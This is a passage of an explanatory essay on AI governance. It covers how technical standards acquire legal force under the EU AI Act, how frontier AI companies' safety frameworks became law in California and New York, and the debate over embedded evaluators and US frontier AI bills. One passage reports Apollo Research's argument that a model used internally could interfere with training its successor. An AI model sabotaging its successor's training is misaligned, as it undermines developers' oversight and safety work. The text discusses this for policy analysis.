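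The Model Context Protocol was developed so quickly that its first version left out how a tool should check who was connecting to it. The developers added rules for this four months later. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports on a discussion at which some participants complained that fast-moving private standards for AI agents remain opaque. The protocol's text is public, so the complaint makes most sense if it is about how companies decide what goes into such standards.

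### Who gains from the winning standard

Companies usually benefit from having a common standard, but each wants its own design to be the standard. Suppose two companies sell incompatible products. If both adopt company A's design, A earns 3 and B earns 2, because B has to redesign its products. If both adopt B's design, A earns 2 and B earns 3. If they fail to agree, each earns 1. Both would rather accept the other's design than have no standard, so they will probably agree on one, but they have good reason to fight over which.

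*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who wins disputes over international standards. It covers ISO, IEC and the private board that writes international accounting standards, and draws on surveys of companies in the United States and several European countries. Büthe and Mattli argue that a company needs to hear about a proposal early enough to change the text, and needs a national organisation that can represent its view effectively. They also argue that technical skill and market size matter less than one might expect.

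European countries typically have one recognised national body for product standards, which fits well with ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations and only a loose coordinator. As a result, European companies reported being better informed about product standards and having more influence over them than American companies did. In accounting, the United States had a single strong national standard-setter while most European countries did not, and the Americans had the advantage.

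This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because a general European or American advantage can't explain both results. But the surveys rely on companies' own views of their influence, and a manager may not know why a committee chose one text over another. The argument also applies to standards set by committees, not to those set by open competition. When a protocol spreads through the market, as the Model Context Protocol did, companies that already have many users and developers have the advantage, and most of the leading ones in AI are American.

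### Statutes, public purchasing and trade rules

A legislature can make a private standard compulsory by referring to it. American states do this when they adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. A statute can also treat a standard as one benchmark among several. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, listed ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, among the benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. The legislature later postponed the act. When a law names a particular edition of a standard, the text stays fixed until lawmakers update it, but a law that refers to the latest version lets a private committee change what the law requires.

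Governments can also require a standard in their purchasing contracts. This binds only companies that want to sell to them, but a large buyer can influence what suppliers offer to everyone else. The US government tried to promote Open Systems Interconnection this way, but federal agencies were not a large enough market to displace TCP/IP.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows such standards for a legitimate purpose is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. In 2002 Peru won a case against a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such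 as "Pacific sardines". The European Union had to change its law even though the standard was voluntary.

The organisation that wrote the standard must also qualify as an international standardising body. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that such a body must be open to all WTO members, and that a group countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. AI standards written by an informal group of like-minded governments may therefore have no special status in trade law, even if they are good. Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new appeals.

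### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU has the most developed system for giving standards legal effect. Since 1985, much of its product safety law has set the results products must achieve and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this model, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data protection and online platforms.

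*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes how a technical standard acquires legal force in the EU. The European Commission asks a standards body for a standard, and experts write it. National bodies comment and vote on the draft, and the standards body publishes the text. National bodies must then adopt it as a national standard "without any alteration". Finally, the Commission assesses whether the text fits the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

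Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts must presume that a product which follows the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the product does not comply. Companies may meet the legal requirements in another way, but they then lose this protection.

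In James Elliott (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock made it swell, cracking the floors and walls. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such material. The judges held that they could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. They noted that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the development of these standards. But they also held that the legal presumption that comes with meeting a standard did not decide whether the rock was of good enough quality under Irish sales law, so a company can follow a harmonised standard and still lose a contract case.

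Public.Resource.Org (2024) began when two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies claimed copyright, and the EU's General Court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they formed part of EU law. It did not abolish copyright in standards. In mid-2025, Pouget and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the litigation would affect the standards bodies' income from sales.

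### One requirement of the AI Act, with and without a standard

The AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk because it can seriously harm people's rights. Article 9 requires a company that sells such software to identify the risks, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". One risk is that the software unfairly gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, many of whom have been ill or have cared for children. The company can test for this and change the model, but some unfair rejections will probably remain. Article 9 does not specify how many are acceptable.

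JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for filling in the detail. Its second working group is drafting a risk management standard, prEN 18228. According to DIN, Germany's national standards body, the draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If the Commission eventually cites such a standard, a company's legal position would change.

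| | Without a cited standard | With a cited standard |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what Article 9 requires | The company interprets the law itself, with help from lawyers, guides or other standards | The company follows the clauses that an annex links to the Act |
| Technical documentation | A detailed description of how it met the requirement | A list of the standards it applied, with a description of its risk management system |
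| Dispute with an authority | The company has to justify its approach | The authority has to show that the software does not comply |
| Level of acceptable risk | The company chooses a level and defends it | The company still chooses, under criteria that it set according to the standard |

In both cases the company must run a risk management process for as long as the software is in use, test the software and keep records, but it can assess its own compliance. The difference is greater for biometric systems such as remote face recognition, where a provider that has not fully applied cited standards must bring in an outside assessor.

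Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can check it. They expect AI standards to rely on expert judgement because the field is too varied and has too little experience to draw on. If so, the presumption mostly protects companies that followed a sound procedure. An authority that finds a very high number of unfair rejections could still argue that the company's criteria were not objective, or that the results disprove compliance. The strength of the protection will be hard to judge until authorities and courts have dealt with real cases.

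### The delay and the new timetable

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission formally requested standards by 30 April 2025 in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Legislators did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the committee spent much of its time working from a law that could still change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed the April deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

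The committee's working methods also slow it down. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who need broad agreement to move a draft forward and often receive contradictory comments from different countries. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure" and explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. This saves time, but a company could follow a standard with faults that reviewers had already found.

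The committee's first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, the procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI. It entered the enquiry on 30 October 2025 and went to a formal vote despite the shortcut. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance. The Commission then cited it, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert), almost three and a half years after the request.

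Meanwhile, the EU changed the law. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives missing standards as one reason for moving the deadlines:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In late 2026 EN 18286 was still the only cited standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management draft was in public enquiry in Germany until 11 November. The company selling hiring software could therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not yet for its risk management under Article 9.

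*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mostly gave companies more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The extra time helps companies somewhat, since they can see the standards before they have to comply. But it also means that volunteers on a private committee helped to delay an act of the EU legislature by finishing late. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to issue its own common specifications when standards are late, but Pouget and colleagues found no public sign by mid-2025 that it meant to do so.

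In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to the system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, clarify the use of common specifications and accept more outside technical documents. Four years would still be slow for AI, where the Model Context Protocol went from publication to use by Anthropic's main competitors in about five months.

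The most capable AI models are further from having harmonised standards. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The Commission's role in the drafting is also in dispute. In December 2024 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the committee's work. The European Commission (2025) replied the following month that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it, and that it could only review standards after they had been drafted. Yet according to its own FAQ, officials attend JTC 21 meetings and check that drafts fit the Act. The reply is also hard to reconcile with James Elliott, in which the Commission's control over the process was one reason for treating these standards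 as EU law. The group complained, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A popular standard without a presumption

While JTC 21 was drafting EN 18286, ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which they had published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation sets AI policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects problems. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic obtained certificates within about a year of publication. A certificate shows that the organisation has a working management system, but not that any particular model is safe.

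European committees generally prefer to adopt international standards, partly because of world trade rules, but the Commission asked for a new one because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI around its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company may reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 paperwork for EN 18286, but the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

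This burdens companies that sell in many countries, but adopting the international standard unchanged would have been worse, because authorities would have had to presume compliance based on a system that was not designed to meet the Act's requirements.

### Standards between regulation and assurance

In April 2026, a participant in a discussion among people from several countries described a sequence in which public debate leads to principles, then regulation, then standards that show how to carry out the regulation. The last step is assurance, which means checking through tests or audits that a system does what its developer promises. The EU's product safety system is a formal version of this sequence, and other countries do something similar less formally. Tanner and colleagues reported the discussion, in which participants spoke anonymously, and the Brookings Institution, an American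 think tank, published the account in July.

If the standard is missing from this sequence, an auditor has only the law's general wording to check against, and two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same hiring software. In practice, standards often appear in a different order. ISO/IEC 42001 came out before the final AI Act, and the Model Context Protocol spread without any regulation to implement.

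Participants disagreed about whether to write human rights requirements into technical standards. One argued that standards are strong because they are not political instruments, and that making them political would weaken the international agreement they depend on. China, the United States and European countries can agree on a method for measuring error rates much more easily than on which errors violate someone's rights. The opposing view was that standards development must consider human rights frameworks, constitutional commitments and international law.

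The hiring example partly supports the second view. If the standard leaves out rights, the company decides how many unfair rejections are acceptable. But a committee of technical experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the answer, is not obviously a better choice. It would be more defensible for legislators or regulators to set the acceptable level and for a standards committee to specify how to measure it. Neither the Act nor the draft risk management standard sets that level.

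Another participant distinguished between interoperability, a technical goal in which systems can exchange and use information, and compatibility, in which different rules can coexist. Compatibility is the more realistic goal for laws. People who confuse the two may present a contested policy choice as a technical necessity.

The discussion centred on a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which tries to show how the many AI rules and guidelines connect. The report sorts them into layers by how abstract they are, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. It calls an instrument an anchor if others build on it, and a hook if it builds on an anchor in another layer or subject area. An instrument can be both. One example is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies voluntarily disclose how they manage AI risks. The framework is an anchor for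 other instruments on risk management, and a hook when it connects to the AI Act's transparency duties.

Participants thought the OECD's AI principles came closest to a universal anchor, and warned that calling too many instruments anchors would make the label useless. They also suggested maps showing companies where complying with one instrument largely satisfies others. Such maps could save a lot of duplicated work, especially for small companies, but they would not settle a company's legal position. Even if a map showed that ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with most of EN 18286, an EU authority would presume conformity only for a company that followed EN 18286.

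## How company practice becomes a legal requirement

The European Commission has not requested harmonised standards for the most capable AI models, so much of what governments now require of their developers started as the developers' own policies. Company practice often becomes law in roughly this order:

1. One company adopts a practice, perhaps because an accident would ruin its reputation.
2. Rivals copy it when customers, employees or officials start asking why they haven't.
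3. An industry association writes the practice down.
4. Governments ask every company in the field to follow it, through guidance, summit pledges or conditions on funding.
5. A legislature makes it compulsory, or a court treats it as the least that a careful company would do.

A court can skip several of these steps. In March 1928 two tugs sailed into a storm off New Jersey and lost the coal barges they were towing. Working radios would have picked up the weather warnings. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios, though many captains brought their own. The tugs' owner argued that it had done what most of the industry did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Courts more often accept common practice as good evidence of reasonable care, which gives companies a reason to help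 shape it.

### Why companies and regulators both accept it

Suppose two companies sell the same product, and a safety check costs money but makes no visible difference to customers. If both run the check, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 2, because an accident at either company would hurt both. If only one runs it, that company earns 1 and its cheaper rival earns 4. Each company earns more by skipping the check whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn 2. A fine of 1.5 for skipping would make running the check more profitable. A company that ran it would earn 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival ran it too, and 1 instead of 0.5 if its rival didn't. A careful company can therefore gain from a law that binds its rivals as well as itself. Agreements on technical standards hold more easily, because a company that leaves a shared design loses the benefits of compatibility.

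Companies may also support a mild rule to avoid a strict one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. Anthropic, which already had such a policy, endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed a European code as compliant with California's rules.

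These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a company that wants to restrain its rivals and one that wants to avoid stricter rules may both support the same bill. A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would place a new burden on that company.

Regulators accept company practice largely because they don't know enough to write a detailed rule themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims. Some legislators admit that they lack expertise. Senator Adam Schiff of California, who has since introduced a bill on frontier AI, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was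 "far from an expert" on the subject. Officials who could not have written the rule may also struggle to notice what the companies left out of it.

### Gene synthesis screening

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. Some orders could help a customer make a dangerous pathogen, so by the mid-2000s several companies were checking sequences and customers before shipping. The checks slow down orders and cost money, especially when an expert has to review a suspicious result, and honest customers get nothing extra in return.

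In 2009 gene synthesis companies disagreed over how thoroughly to screen orders. A mainly German trade association was drafting a code that required experts to review suspicious orders. Two larger companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper automated check. After criticism they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and its Harmonized Screening Protocol, published that November, kept human review. The five founders said they accounted for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their combined share made the protocol the industry norm, but companies outside the group could still save money by screening less.

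In October 2010, the US health department published voluntary guidance advising companies to screen both customers and sequences. It revised the guidance in 2023 to cover more products and give customers a role.

An executive order of October 2023 linked screening to federal money. Under the framework that the White House science office issued in April 2024, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The government used its influence over buyers to reach companies it did not regulate directly, much as the National Institutes of Health had used grants to enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.

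The United States therefore had no law requiring commercial suppliers to screen at the start of 2026. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission had included screening duties in its proposed Biotech Act in December 2025. More than sixteen years after companies agreed on the protocol, the United States and the European Union were still working on binding rules.

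Agreement within an industry is evidently not enough to produce a law. The companies had a written protocol, most of the market and repeated government support. But their success at organising themselves may have made legislation look less urgent, and the next president could easily reopen a requirement based on an executive order.

### The first frontier safety frameworks

AI companies went through the same early steps much faster. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI published a draft of its own in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

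These policies are roughly conditional promises. A company names a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It tests its models for signs that they have reached that level and commits to particular safeguards if it finds them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached such a level, so it released the model with tighter security against theft and stronger filters against misuse.

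Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has published guidance on what a safety framework should contain and arranged for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It began without a protocol that all members had to follow, unlike the gene synthesis consortium, and each company still sets its own thresholds.

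Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies and issued a list of suggested practices, including the kind of conditional policy that Anthropic had adopted weeks earlier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level.

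### How Europe, California and New York used the frameworks

The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gave little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess each model against it and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

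Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Penalty |
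|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies (from 2023) | The company that wrote the policy | Test for dangerous capabilities and apply the promised safeguards | None set by the policies |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Companies that signed | Publish a framework with risk thresholds, and stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Follow a framework, report on each model to the AI Office, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents | None for leaving the code. Breaches of the AI Act can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
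| SB 53, California (in force January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Mainly large developers, under thresholds like California's | Publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

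California's law makes the promise to have a policy and keep to it legally binding, but leaves most of the content to the company. A large developer must explain how it takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but does not have to reach any particular level of safety. It can change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

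SB 53 gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones that the state attorney general can check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was unclear about when those safeguards applied. Before 2026 such a dispute would mainly have affected OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53 it could lead to a penalty, which also gives companies a reason to write more clearly or promise less.

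The code partly remedies this, because it sets out in more detail what a framework must cover and the AI Office can question the resulting framework. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use the code.

### How well companies kept their voluntary promises

Researchers have measured compliance most directly for an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House from July 2023. The eight commitments included testing by outside experts, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke these commitments into specific indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly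 disclosed.

The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores count only what a company made public, so a zero means that an outsider could not confirm that the company had kept its commitment. The company may still have had good security, since there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study also does not compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the commitments, so even OpenAI's high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed its behaviour.

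One part of the Seoul commitments was easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. In a 2025 study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Lily Stelling and colleagues found 12 published frameworks, while 20 companies had signed the commitments. They also assessed the quality of the frameworks, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

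The companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Even 52% is well short of the study's standard, and a law that adopted industry practice would have most of the same gaps. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and data from which to develop their methods.

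A company may also publish a framework without following it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for it until weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The Seoul text left room for this kind of dispute because it called for transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

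### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up. In February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment and adopted a new version of the policy, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

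This is the same problem as in the example of the two companies, because a developer that pauses alone is at a disadvantage if its rivals continue. OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception in April 2025, reserving the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made the change. The law did not prevent it, because a developer must follow its current framework and explain any changes, but need not keep its earlier promises. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, but there is no penalty for breaking that pledge.

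In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised more disclosure, including regular risk reports and some outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the report as the updated review anticipated. Outside criticism can evidently affect how a company describes its risks, but it is much less clear whether it can make a company stop.

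### Evaluators move inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mostly at a distance and on the company's terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described its arrangements as a way to confirm safety claims and find blind spots. But METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

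In a pilot earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had gone further by giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies were using themselves, a risk that a test shortly before public release can easily miss.

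Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside a company. A model can cause harm while only employees are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which an outsider testing a finished model can't observe. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had something to gain because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing does not depend on Apollo's interests.

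In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and called on its competitors to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. About four weeks later, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see material too sensitive to publish and give the public their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

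Under its terms with Anthropic, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. These terms give it more freedom than it had at OpenAI in June. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, or a settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also has a business helping clients use Anthropic's models, and publishing a damaging report about those models may hurt that business.

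Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. The comparison with banks is weakest on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Still, a report that Anthropic can't veto has some value, because ending the arrangement after a critical report would be public.

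Even with legal authority, supervisors may defer too much to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks where they were stationed. An examiner who spends years in a company's offices comes to depend on its staff for information and may start to see problems as they do.

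The federal government took up the practice in a weaker form. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

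An external auditor could meet this deadline with much less access than METR has at Anthropic. As the practice spread from one company to six, the government asked for a version that all six would accept. A law could restore the stronger version, but only if legislators specify the access they want instead of just requiring an audit.

### Three bills in Congress

Schiff wrote in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions and that a law should require every company to have them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

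| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main approach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, which models must meet | Discussion draft of 2 December with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before a model's release | Schiff announced its introduction in the Senate on 3 December |
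| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Transparency and outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Original version in House committees since July, with a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act would change the practice most. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, and the company could not end their access by cancelling an agreement. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, which no company has adopted as a standing practice. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, explained why companies should not be left to decide these matters themselves by saying, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release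 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Supporters of private verifiers reply that government testers would not know what to test. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the FRONTIER approach, argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The point about expertise is fair, but it applies to private organisations too. Government evaluators could use tests that METR or Apollo develop, while a private verifier would still need some protection from the company that hires it.

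The FRONTIER Act is a bill that closely follows earlier company practice. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework that takes account of industry best practice. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. The July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, including SB 53, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

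The MONITOR Act would formalise something the government already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps since April 2026 amount to a licensing regime, even though the administration denied creating one in an executive order of 2 June. A statute would at least give companies known procedures instead of negotiations with officials.

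Anthropic tried to shape federal AI safety law by pitching its own draft bill to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the federal law would override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stricter rules. Anthropic called its proposals sensible, but it agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

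Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER bill differed less on the power to block a model than this criticism suggests. Both reserved emergency orders for imminent risks and used nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage, which they share with SB 53. The FRONTIER bill was stricter in other respects, notably in requiring the government to license verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Anthropic's draft would only have required evaluators to register.

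None of the three bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the next Congress passed it in March 2027, companies could lawfully keep government evaluators out until about September 2028.

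## How routine contact between officials produces rules

Officials who already have legal powers at home can often make common rules with their foreign counterparts without any new law. Securities regulators, for example, have agreed on how to help each other investigate insider trading. Suppose someone in New York buys shares through a bank in Hong Kong just before a takeover. The US regulator cannot order the Hong Kong bank to hand over its records, but Hong Kong's regulator can, and can then pass them on. In 2002 the regulators' international association drew up a standard agreement for such requests, and more than 120 regulators have since signed it. The agreement is not legally binding, but a regulator must show that it can obtain and share such records before signing, and some governments changed their laws so that their regulators could sign.

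### What officials with the same job do together

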